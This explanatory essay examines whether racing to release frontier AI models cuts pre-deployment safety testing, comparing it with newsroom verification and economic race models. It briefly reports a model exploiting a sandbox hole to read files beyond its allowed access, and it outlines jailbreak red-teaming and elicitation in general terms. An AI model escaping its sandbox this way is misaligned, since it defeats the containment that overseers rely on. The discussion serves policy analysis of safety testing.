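# Racing to release AI models first, and what it costs safety testing before release

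## What is tested before a model is released, and what newsrooms check before publishing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build them, and each wants its next model to reach customers first. Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing a developer does before release, often with outside organisations, to look for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weak safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), the results help the company decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what safety research to do next.

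Newsrooms have faced a similar choice for much longer. A common complaint about the press is that reporters check less when they are chasing a scoop, a story that one outlet publishes before its rivals. Judging whether rivalry between AI developers shortens safety testing in the same way requires a fairly exact description of the testing, because losing a week badly damages some parts of it and hardly affects others.

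### The stages of an evaluation

Work starts before the model is finished. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which test results require which safeguards or delays. In it, the company lists the abilities it would not accept in a model without safeguards, such as giving people with basic technical training serious help in making a biological weapon. Staff then work with specialists in biology or computer security to determine how an attack would proceed and which step would stop most people.

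The tests of dangerous abilities are based on that exercise. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of common practice from the developers' own industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes tests that range from cheap to very expensive. In the cheapest, testers run the new model on standard question sets and compare its scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If the new model does consistently worse on biology, that may be enough evidence of safety in that area. A more thorough test examines a single obstacle. If experts believe that poor laboratory technique is what holds novices back, for example, testers check whether the model can talk a novice through laboratory procedures. In the most expensive tests, researchers simulate a large part of the attack. They give some novices the model and others only ordinary online resources,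 set everyone a safe substitute for the real task, and compare success rates. For hacking, they put the model in a test environment and see whether it can find and exploit a new flaw from start to finish without human help.

Developers test a model's conduct as well as its abilities, because a model may be able to do something harmful but reliably decline, or have little ability but use it recklessly. Anthropic asks whether the model did the right thing for a given input. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test sets, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which stress-tests the model's behaviour.

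Testers try to draw out a model's full ability, a process called elicitation, because a low score proves little if they prompted the model badly. They rephrase questions, give the model tools, allow it more attempts, and build scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a long task in many steps. Where they can, they use a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Otherwise a low score could mean that the model refused rather than that it lacked the ability, and a user who later got around the refusal could still use that ability. METR, one of the main outside testing organisations, compared developers' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share an intention not to underestimate the model. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies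 should report results both with the safeguards on and with them off.

Next, testers try to get past the model's safeguards using jailbreaks, which are tricks, often just clever wording, that get a model to do what its training or filters should prevent. Engineers fix the weaknesses the testers find, and then the testers try again. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes such a programme, with testers inside and outside the company, and cites it as part of the evidence that the model resists jailbreaks better than its predecessors.

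External evaluators are organisations outside the developer, such as METR, Apollo Research or the UK government's AI Security Institute. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), they usually query a checkpoint (a saved version of the model at one stage of training) over an interface from their own offices. They see the answers and sometimes the model's written reasoning, but rarely its internal workings. They may also have little to compare their results with. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which METR had only OpenAI's assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal ones. Developers have also committed less firmly to outside testing than to any other stage. Anthropic's framework provides for it "as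 appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible", and a tight launch schedule is an obvious reason it might not be feasible. OpenAI has since begun to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access, as described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

The developer reports these tests in a public document called a system card. The card for Claude Opus 5, for example, covers the model's training, its evaluations, the external testing and Anthropic's process for assessing risk. System cards do include unflattering findings. In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had watched the model exploit a hole in its sandbox, the sealed testing environment, and read files it should not have been able to reach. The company rated the incident as low in severity.

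The last step is deciding whether to release the model. In the typical arrangement the Frontier Model Forum describes, the people who decide are not the people who test. They have the authority to stop a release, and they formally accept whatever risk remains. The decision can require judgment as well as test results. With Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could help with novel chemical and biological weapons or only with known ones. It judged that the model fell short of the higher threshold, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If commercial pressure affects any part of the process, it seems likely to affect unclear judgments made when a launch date is already set.

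### Which steps need the calendar

Some of this work is limited mainly by computing power. A developer can finish its question sets sooner by running thousands of questions at once on more machines. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum gave "within days" as the time for comparisons that rely mostly on automated question sets, and it expected automation to shorten testing times further.

Other steps depend on people or have to be done in order. The Forum estimated that bottleneck tests on a model near a threshold take from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if something odd turns up. Full simulations with human volunteers are so demanding that the Forum suggests running them periodically, to gauge the general level of risk, instead of before every release. More chips would not help a novice finish a laboratory exercise faster. Safeguard tests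 have to be done in order because nobody can attack a repaired filter until an engineer has repaired it. Elicitation requires both computing and people. The runs use computing, but between them somebody has to examine why the model failed, decide whether the fault lay in the model or the test, and rebuild the test.

A company can do much of the slow work while the model is still training, including writing tests, recruiting experts and signing contracts with outside evaluators. Work that needs both a near-final model and human attention has to wait, so a sudden change of launch date cuts into the time available for it. A well-prepared developer might lose a week and miss very little, but one that starts looking for biologists only when training ends would have trouble even with a month.

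### What newsrooms check

Verification is the checking a newsroom does before it publishes a claim. Suppose an official tells a reporter that a minister took a bribe. The reporter looks for a second source who knows this independently of the official. The reporter then puts the claim to the minister and allows time for an answer, partly out of fairness and partly because the answer may show that the story is wrong. An editor who did not report the story reads the draft, asks how the reporter knows each thing in it, and decides whether to publish it.

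Pictures and posts from social media need other checks. Fergus Bell, then an editor at the Associated Press, described some of his agency's checks at a panel that the trade site Journalism.co.uk covered in *How journalists juggle speedy reporting with verification*. Staff look for the earliest copy of the material, examine the history of the account that posted it, and compare the material with official reports. Nathalie Malinarich of the BBC told the same panel that "being first is not as important as being right", but Mark Jones of Reuters said his agency will report a rumour before confirming or disproving it if the rumour may significantly move market prices. These editors were describing their own standards in public, so their statements are evidence of what the profession believes it should do, not of what happens when a rival is about to publish.

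Besides checking, newsrooms use corrections and embargoes. A correction is a public statement that something published was wrong, together with the right version. Under an embargo, reporters get information early on condition that nobody publishes it before a set time.

AI testing partly resembles the checking of a news story. An external evaluator does some of the work of a second source, and the executive who approves a release has roughly the same role as an editor. Both processes also involve waits that money can't shorten much, such as waiting for a minister to return a call. But a news story makes a limited number of claims, and an editor can check each one. A model will receive requests that no tester thought of, so its evaluation has no natural end and somebody has to choose when to stop. People can therefore cut testing more easily without anyone, including themselves, noticing.

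### Four things a race can cost

"Less testing" can mean several different things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The plainest effect of racing is fewer days for testing. Suppose a developer has set aside fifteen working days. On the fourth, a rival announces a launch for the following week, and management brings its own release forward, so testing stops on the eighth. Two biologists who had agreed to read transcripts in the third week never see them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most external evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on outside access, report that evaluators often get much less, in some cases a week.

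Tests can also become shallower, even when the testing period stays the same. Suppose an outside laboratory keeps its full three weeks but has to test two models at once because both companies are hurrying. It reruns last year's hacking exercises with the standard tools, and the model solves four out of twenty. Nobody has time to discover that eleven of the failures came from a broken file path, so the laboratory publishes a score of 20 per cent, which may understate what the model can do. Short access makes such errors more likely. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find the obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new methods, build their own scaffolding or repeat tests that failed.

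The model that testers examine may also differ from the one released. In a hypothetical case, testers receive a checkpoint on the first of the month and find that it refuses nearly every dangerous question about nerve agents. Chemistry students in an early trial complain that it also refuses to help with their homework, so the developer spends two more weeks training it to be more compliant and then releases it. The system card still reports the earlier checkpoint's refusal rate. A developer can give testers more time by handing the model over earlier, but an earlier checkpoint is likely to differ more from the final one, as Charnock and colleagues concede of the 20-day standard. To give testers enough time and still get results for the released model, a developer has to test early and then test the final version again, which takes time just when a racing company has the least of it.

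Finally, sound test results can arrive too late to affect the release. Suppose an evaluator has had enough time, tested thoroughly and worked on the right version, and reports on Monday afternoon that a simple trick gets past the safeguard against writing malware. The launch is on Tuesday morning. The company has already invited customers and briefed journalists, and the executive in charge decides that it can deal with the problem in an update.

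It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, comes closest to measuring it. The study examined how companies responded to outside findings in general. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response. The 154 would include any flaw that a company fixed quietly without crediting the finder, and a finding can go unanswered for many reasons besides lateness. Still, the figure is a reason not to assume that a completed test changes what the developer does.

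Critics of the race to release models first say that fear of being beaten by a rival makes developers test less, much as it makes reporters check less. Others argue that competition can reward careful checking, because customers and readers have reason to leave a developer or newsroom that keeps getting things wrong. A third group thinks the days before release are the wrong period to measure, since developers use their models internally before release and keep testing and changing them afterward.

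## The view that racing to be first cuts checking

In the strongest form of the critics' argument, even editors and developers who value accuracy and suffer for their mistakes will check less than they would like to if a rival might publish or release first. The economist Shahanaghi (2022) built a mathematical model of this argument for news in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*.

### Publishing without confirmation

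In the model, several news outlets hear of the same story, which may be true or false. Each looks for a source who can confirm it, such as a police contact after a terrorist attack. Confirmation eventually arrives, at a random time, if the story is true, and never arrives if it is false. Each outlet can publish only once, at any time, and does so immediately if it gets confirmation. It can also publish without confirmation, which Shahanaghi calls faking, although the outlet invents nothing and the story may well be true.

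The nth outlet to publish a story earns k_n·α if the story is true and k_n·α − β if it is false. Here k_n is the readership available to the nth outlet, which typically falls as n rises. Credibility, α, is the readers' estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the outlet had confirmation when it published. The penalty, β, is the damage to the outlet's reputation when the truth comes out. An outlet that never publishes earns nothing. Readers can't see whether an outlet confirmed a given story, but they know how outlets tend to behave, and they trust an outlet less if it often publishes without confirmation.

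Even a monopolist fakes, meaning it publishes without confirmation, if the penalty for an error (β) is small enough. Suppose the whole readership is worth 1 (k) and the penalty is 0.7. If readers trusted the outlet completely, publishing a false story would still earn it 0.3, while waiting for a confirmation that never comes would earn it nothing. If the story is true, the outlet loses nothing by publishing early. It therefore fakes some of the time, and readers' trust settles at β/k, or 0.7, where faking just breaks even and three in ten reports are unconfirmed.

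The monopolist is worse off as a result, because it earns 0.7 on a true story, while a fully trusted outlet would earn 1. Shahanaghi proves that a monopolist that could bind itself in advance would never fake. Part of the problem would therefore exist even without rivals, because nobody outside the newsroom can see the checking.

### Two outlets and one story

A monopoly publisher always waits for confirmation when it would lose more from an error than the readership is worth. Competition may lead a publisher not to wait, because a rival could publish first.

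Suppose an outlet thinks a story is 60 per cent likely to be true. The first outlet to publish gains a readership worth 1, the second gains nothing, and an outlet that publishes an error loses 1.2. If the outlet has no rival and readers trust it fully, publishing immediately has an expected value of 1 − 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.52. The outlet waits for confirmation instead, which is worth 0.60 because a monopolist in the model loses nothing by delaying and will eventually publish the story if it is true.

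If a second outlet is equally good at finding sources and both wait, each has an even chance of confirming a true story first, so waiting is worth only 0.30. Publishing immediately is still worth 0.52 while readers trust the report. Each outlet would therefore rather fake than wait, even though the penalty for an error exceeds the value of the entire readership. Both will wait for confirmation only if they think the story has at most a 2/7 chance (about 29 per cent) of being true.

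Each outlet fakes at unpredictable moments, because readers would know that a report published in the first second had nothing behind it. Readers discount what they see. Solving Shahanaghi's equations numerically for this example gives a credibility of about 0.74 when the outlets' belief is 60 per cent. About one in ten reports published at that moment would be false. Faking would then be worth about 0.26 to an outlet, less than the 0.30 each could expect if both could promise to wait. The race leaves both outlets and their readers worse off, and neither outlet can fix this alone.

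The problem eases with time. As minutes pass without a report, both outlets grow more doubtful of the story, because somebody would probably have confirmed it by now if it were true. Greater doubt makes faking riskier, so readers have reason to trust a later report more, and that extra trust makes up for the risk of being beaten while waiting. If each outlet needs an hour on average to confirm a true story, about 40 minutes without a report would lower both outlets' confidence in the story to the 2/7 threshold, after which they would publish only what they had confirmed.

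A rival's report can reverse the improvement. This can't happen in the example, because the second outlet to publish gets nothing. But where coming second still brings readers, one outlet's report makes the others surer that the story is true, so they expect a smaller penalty and may rush to publish without finding a source of their own. Shahanaghi calls this the copycat effect. In one of her simulations, each of the first four reports set off a jump in faking among the remaining outlets. Readers might see five outlets agree when at most one had confirmed anything.

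In the model, an outlet with weaker sources fakes more because it is more likely to be beaten while it waits. If AI developers behave similarly, those struggling to keep up would be the first to cut their testing. Adding another outlet lowers credibility early on but can raise it later, because an additional newsroom staying silent is further evidence that the story is false.

Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, describes a later version of Shahanaghi's paper as the only one in the literature on the trade-off between speed and accuracy in news to find an adverse effect of competition. Others have found that competition can make outlets more careful. Shahanaghi's model shows that competition could make sensible outlets less careful under certain conditions, but it doesn't show whether real outlets behave this way.

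### Teams that trade safety for speed

A model of AI development leads more directly to a similar conclusion. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

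Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how far a team can make up for lower capability by skipping precautions. At µ = 1, the least capable team could draw level with the most capable one by abandoning all its precautions while the other kept all of its own. Skill matters more at higher values of µ.

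Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than letting a rival win is worth s × e to it. Lowering safety also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5 and five teams on 0.2. Safety falls as teams are added because lowering it improves a team's chances by as much as before, but the team is less likely to win, and its own safety level matters only if it wins.

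The same paper works out the risk when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
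| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and the risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other values. At half enmity, the risk in the table is higher when teams know only their own. But with two teams at full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is 33 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when each knows both teams' capabilities. Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they reduce it if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that had to take risks.

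Companies that publish benchmark scores are closer to the right-hand column than to the left, which should worry anyone who accepts the paper's model. But in that model the race ends when one competitor wins, and nothing the losers do afterwards matters. AI companies release one product after another, and a company that comes second with one release can still find customers. The paper also assumes that safety work slows development, and it doesn't measure by how much.

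In two newer models, companies can make decisions at more than one point. In *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper on technology races, companies earn profits as they advance and decide when to stop. If the danger is high relative to the profits, each would stop if and only if its rivals did. When they can't quickly see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping another will give way. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds a delay before rivals can see what a company has in-house. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company can build by secretly breaking an agreed pace, and the more tempting it is to do so.

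In these two models the danger comes from secrecy, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals can be dangerous. The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. Knowing how capable a rival is may encourage a developer to take risks, while knowing that the rival has really stopped may make it safe to stop too. In principle, a developer could let others verify how long it tests its models without revealing how capable they are.

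### What people did when they played the race

All of this is theory, and real people might be more patient or more reckless than the equations predict. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants online and paired them, with each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points that round: 2.4 against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. After the fifth round, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so races averaged nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, which the two split if they were level.

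Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything a player had earned. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, and its probability rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Under the 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

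Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that people would play differently when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, with more caution expected at the higher risk, and that their general appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. Average play was almost identical under the two maximums, which is a problem for the theory because the best strategies in the researchers' own simplified version of the game change between those two levels. At 60 per cent it makes sense to start with Unsafe, while at 90 per cent the only stable strategy is to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. In Shahanaghi's model, too, a higher penalty for error never makes outlets less credible and usually makes them more so.

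Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent's last move had been Unsafe. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to keep choosing it.

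The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and missed it in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe. It would be unwise to rely much on the finding about falling behind until someone predicts it in advance and replicates it.

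The experiment's biggest gap as evidence about companies is that every participant had a rival. The researchers varied the risk but not the competition, so the results show how people behave when they compete but can't show that competition makes them less safe. The researchers also caution that the patterns are associations, since each move depends on everything both players did before it. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an unsafe AI model may mostly hurt other people. Companies also have to answer to boards, legal departments and customers who might leave, unlike the online volunteers in the experiment.

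Players in the experiment tended to follow an opponent's Unsafe move even though they already knew the exact odds of a setback and so learned nothing about the danger from it, a result that still seems relevant to AI. Shahanaghi's copycats, by contrast, follow a rival because its report is evidence about whether the story is true. A rival's launch likewise often gives a developer little evidence about whether its own model is safe, but it might still lead the developer to release sooner. However, the players could see their opponent's choice after every round, while a developer sees only the launch date and has to guess how much testing came before it.

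### Who holds the view about AI

Many specialists in AI risk find the argument convincing. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after reading one another's reasons. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about from a list of 24. Competitive dynamics scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

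If companies and governments continued as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at 16.6 per cent on average. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures, the estimate fell to 7 per cent. That drop is one of the largest for any of the risks, although each expert had to imagine what the countermeasures would be.

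These figures are poor evidence that the experts' belief is correct. The definition they received described competition as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so the question assumed the disputed link. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than most, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular. The expert opinion and the experiment are also not fully independent, since Han is one of the Delphi study's many co-authors.

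The same study gives an economic reason for the concern: a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while most of the benefit goes to society at large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the argument to governments. It suggests that officials who considered it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of an AI system.

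In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) used public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to look for the mechanism inside companies. One process he describes is "temporal compression", in which faster development leaves less time for safety checks and discussion, until reviews become more procedural than substantive. He also describes review teams that can advise but can't stop a launch. This is a plausible account of how market pressure could affect safety testing. But public documents rarely record why a company shortened a review. The resignations and public disputes Frimpong also discusses can have many causes besides a rival's launch date.

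### What has to be true for the argument to work

The view depends on three conditions, and each could be true of one market and false of another.

The view holds only if scoop value, the gain from being first rather than second with quality held equal, is large. In news, it may be high for a few minutes and then vanish when everybody has the story. Two AI models are never quite the same product, so a developer that launches two weeks late still has something different to sell. But it could lose a great deal if customers sign long contracts with whoever launches first, or if investors treat second place as a sign of decline. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take no risks if they know nothing about anyone's capability and don't mind who wins, however many teams there are.

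For racing to cut checking, it must also be hard for outsiders to see how much checking was done. If readers could tell a confirmed news report from an unconfirmed one, an outlet would gain nothing by presenting an unconfirmed report as confirmed. AI developers publish more about their checking, in system cards, than newspapers usually do. But a customer who reads that a model passed a set of hacking tests can't easily tell whether the testers had time to fix broken tools and try again. Developers can therefore hide a shallow test more easily than a missing one.

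Finally, penalties for errors have to be small compared with the prize for being first, and how small depends on the number of rivals. In the example of a story that is 60 per cent likely to be true, with a first prize of 1, a monopolist waits for confirmation if the penalty for an error is at least 1. By Shahanaghi's formula, two outlets will both wait only if the penalty is at least 1.75, and five will all wait only if it is at least 2.2. A penalty that was large enough when a market had one leading company may be too small once it has several.

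If a newspaper rushes out a false story that a minister took a bribe, its reputation usually suffers when the truth comes out, because everyone knows which paper published it. Harm from an AI model can be much harder to trace. If a criminal uses a model to improve a piece of malware, the victim may never learn which model it was, or whether another week of testing would have led the developer to prevent that use. The developer might then face no penalty for rushing, even if the damage was severe.

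## The view that competition can reward careful checking

If one outlet rushes out a story and another publishes a day later, readers can compare the two and may conclude that the slower outlet took time to check. In *The newsroom dilemma*, Pant and Trombetta (2025) built a mathematical model in which this gain in reputation can outweigh the fear of losing a scoop. When it does, two competing outlets check more than a single outlet would.

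### Two outlets with a tip each

Readers in the model want to know which of two answers is true, such as whether a minister took a bribe, and both are equally likely at the start. Each outlet privately gets a first signal, such as a tip, that is correct with probability π (between 0.5 and 1). It can publish what the signal suggests immediately, or research the story and publish later. Research always reveals the truth, at a cost c.

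Half of all outlets can't do research, however much they spend, so they always publish immediately. Each of the others draws a new research cost for every story, with all values between −ε and a top cost equally likely. The small negative range stands for stories that journalists would research for their own satisfaction.

The first outlet to publish earns the scoop value, v, and two outlets that publish at the same time split it equally. Every outlet also earns its reputation, which is the probability, from 0 to 1, that readers assign to its being able. If v is 1, being first is worth as much as convincing readers who were certain an outlet was incapable that it is certainly able.

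Readers eventually learn the truth. They also see which outlet published first, or that both published at the same time, but not how long either one worked on its story. If both stories appear at the same time and are right, readers can't tell whether the outlets did the research or just had good tips.

### Why a hasty rival helps

An able monopolist does the research if it costs no more than

c_M = (1 − π)(γ(R) − γ(W)),

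where γ(R) is the outlet's reputation after a correct story and γ(W) its reputation after a wrong one. The factor 1 − π is there because research changes the story only when the tip was wrong. The rest depends on σ, the probability with which readers expect an able outlet to do research. If they expect almost none, they put a correct story down to a good tip, which any outlet could have had. The monopolist's reputation then stays at about 0.5 whether it is right or wrong. Research earns it almost nothing, so it does almost none, as readers expected.

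With two outlets, the highest cost an able outlet will pay is

c_D = ½[1 + (γ(∅) − γ(1))(σ − (2 − σ)π²)] − ½v.

Here γ(∅) is an outlet's reputation when both outlets publish together and both are right. γ(1) is its reputation when readers can tell that it published without research, either because its rival published later or because the two published together and at least one was wrong.

When research is rare, the middle term is tiny and the threshold is close to (1 − v)/2. Only an outlet that did research publishes second, so readers know it is able and its reputation rises to 1. Had it published immediately, its reputation would have stayed near 0.5. Waiting therefore gains the outlet about a half in reputation but loses it half the scoop value. If the rival publishes immediately, the outlet gets none of the scoop value instead of half, and if the rival also waits, it gets half instead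 of all.

Suppose tips are right 70 per cent of the time (π = 0.7), the highest research cost is 2 and ε is close to 0. A monopolist almost never does research. With two outlets and no scoop value (v = 0), an able outlet will pay up to about 0.49 to research a story, so it researches 24.7 per cent of its stories. When v is 0.5, it will pay up to about 0.25 and researches 12.4 per cent. Near v = 1, it does no research.

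Even at its best, this improvement is modest. Because only half the outlets are able, about 74 per cent of reports would be right with no scoop value, compared with 70 per cent under a monopoly. The comparison doesn't depend much on ε being tiny, though. At ε = 0.5, an able monopolist researches about 21 per cent of stories, and two outlets do better than that as long as v is below about 0.94.

In Shahanaghi's model of breaking news, competition makes errors more likely. Pant and Trombetta attribute their opposite result partly to the kind of reputation at stake, because their outlets want readers to think they are able to check stories, and not only that a particular story was right. Their model also has just two outlets. They describe another model, by Andreottola and De Moragas, in which going from one outlet to two increases fact-checking but adding more reduces it, at least when readers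 don't choose to wait for better information.

### What readers can see

Competition stops helping if readers can't see which outlet published first. Readers then judge each outlet separately, and the threshold for doing research with two outlets is c_M − v/2, where c_M is the threshold for a monopolist and v is the value of a scoop. Any positive scoop value therefore makes research less attractive than it would be for a monopolist.

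Competition also reduces research if readers can see exactly how long each outlet worked, because an outlet can then prove its care without a rival to stand beside. A monopolist's threshold becomes 1 − γ(1), while competitors have the same threshold minus v/2. For the worked example, these formulas give the following chances that an able outlet does research:

| What readers see | One outlet | Two outlets, v = 0 | Two outlets, v = 0.5 | Two outlets, v = 1 |
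|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither order nor timing | about 0% | about 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Order of publication only | about 0% | 25% | 12% | about 0% |
| Exact timing | 29% | 29% | 14% | about 0% |

Pant and Trombetta consider the top and bottom rows unrealistic for news and concentrate on the middle one. But the bottom row is the most interesting for anyone who wants more checking, because a monopolist whose work is fully visible does more research than either of two competitors when readers see only the order. In that comparison, making the work visible increases research more than adding a competitor does.

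The middle row also has a weakness. Readers reward an outlet for publishing second, so an outlet might wait, do no research and still get the reward. The main model assumes this doesn't happen. In an appendix, Pant and Trombetta show that outlets won't wait idly if the scoop value is high enough and readers form suitable beliefs about unexpected behaviour. In the worked example, though, the scoop value must be above roughly 0.44, even if readers lose all trust in any outlet that comes second and is wrong. The 25 per cent figure at v = 0 therefore depends on no outlet faking a delay, although an outlet would lose little by doing so when being first is worth nothing.

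The paper also shows that more reliable tips can leave readers worse off. In this version of the model, some readers must decide as soon as news breaks, and others prefer to wait until they are sure. The patient readers act only when one outlet publishes after the other, because otherwise they can't tell whether anyone did the research. If tips become more reliable, perhaps because journalists can search records online, readers give outlets less credit for being right. Able outlets then do less research, and if enough readers are patient, readers as a whole are worse off.

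This result depends heavily on patient readers ignoring unresearched reports, however good those reports become. In the simpler worked example, raising π from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the amount of research only from 24.7 to 24.6 per cent. It also raises the share of correct reports from 74 to 91 per cent, which most readers would probably welcome.

The model predicts that competition improves reporting on stories that can wait and worsens it on urgent ones. Pant and Trombetta contrast the 2017 investigation of sexual abuse in Hollywood with the confused coverage after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. They also cite the media scholar Beth Knobel, who found that nine American newspapers devoted a growing share of their reporting to watchdog journalism between 1991 and 2011, with a marked rise after 2006. This trend fits the prediction, but other things also changed in those years, so it doesn't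 show that competition was the cause.

### The race to the top

Pant and Trombetta suggest that their argument also applies to technology companies, and people in AI have their own version, called the "race to the top". Under this argument, a leading developer adopts a safety practice, customers, recruits and officials come to expect it, and other developers copy it so as not to look worse. Dubach writes in *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic's safety mission began with the idea of a laboratory that would raise its rivals' standards.

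Part of the argument is that safety helps sell models. A bank that lets a model act on its systems has a lot to lose if the model misbehaves, and might pay more for one it trusts. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand. Anthropic presents itself to investors in the same way. In the opening pages of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, the company says it must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of AI.

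Fear of a safety failure is also supposed to make developers check their models more carefully. According to Morningstar, a failure could expose a developer to legal liability and tighter regulation, raise its security spending, slow its deployments and damage business customers' trust. But in the same analysis, Morningstar advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Investors who follow that advice will see safety as both a benefit and an expense.

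A public disaster would be the most severe of these penalties. Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, so readers can't tell from the warning how much the fear of a disaster affects a launch decision.

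Fear of a disaster also may not lead companies to test enough. A company can't lose more than it is worth, even if the damage to other people is far greater. And if one developer caused a disaster, governments would probably impose new rules on all of them, so the careless developer would bear only part of the burden, and careful ones couldn't avoid their share by testing their own models well.

Supporters of the race to the top can point out that rival developers have published similar safety frameworks. But as Dubach notes, this doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the others to improve, since all the companies face the same regulatory pressure. The evidence would be stronger if rivals had copied an expensive practice that no government was about to require.

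Developers can also loosen their frameworks. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentator's newsletter, recounts how Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its framework in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In this case, pressure from rivals had the opposite effect to the one the race to the top predicts.

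Anthropic's filing suggests that a company may host outside testers for the sake of its reputation but still be unwilling to fall behind its rivals. As the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company will host embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but it will take the other steps in its plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. He also understands Anthropic to claim in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

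In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes mandatory testing of the most powerful models by a qualified third party, and a government power to block releases that pose unacceptable risks. He compares this to how regulators treat aircraft. His stated reason is that the dangers have become clear enough to regulate, not that the race to the top failed. Still, someone who expected competition alone to produce enough testing would have little reason to propose such a law.

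### What a scoop is worth in news

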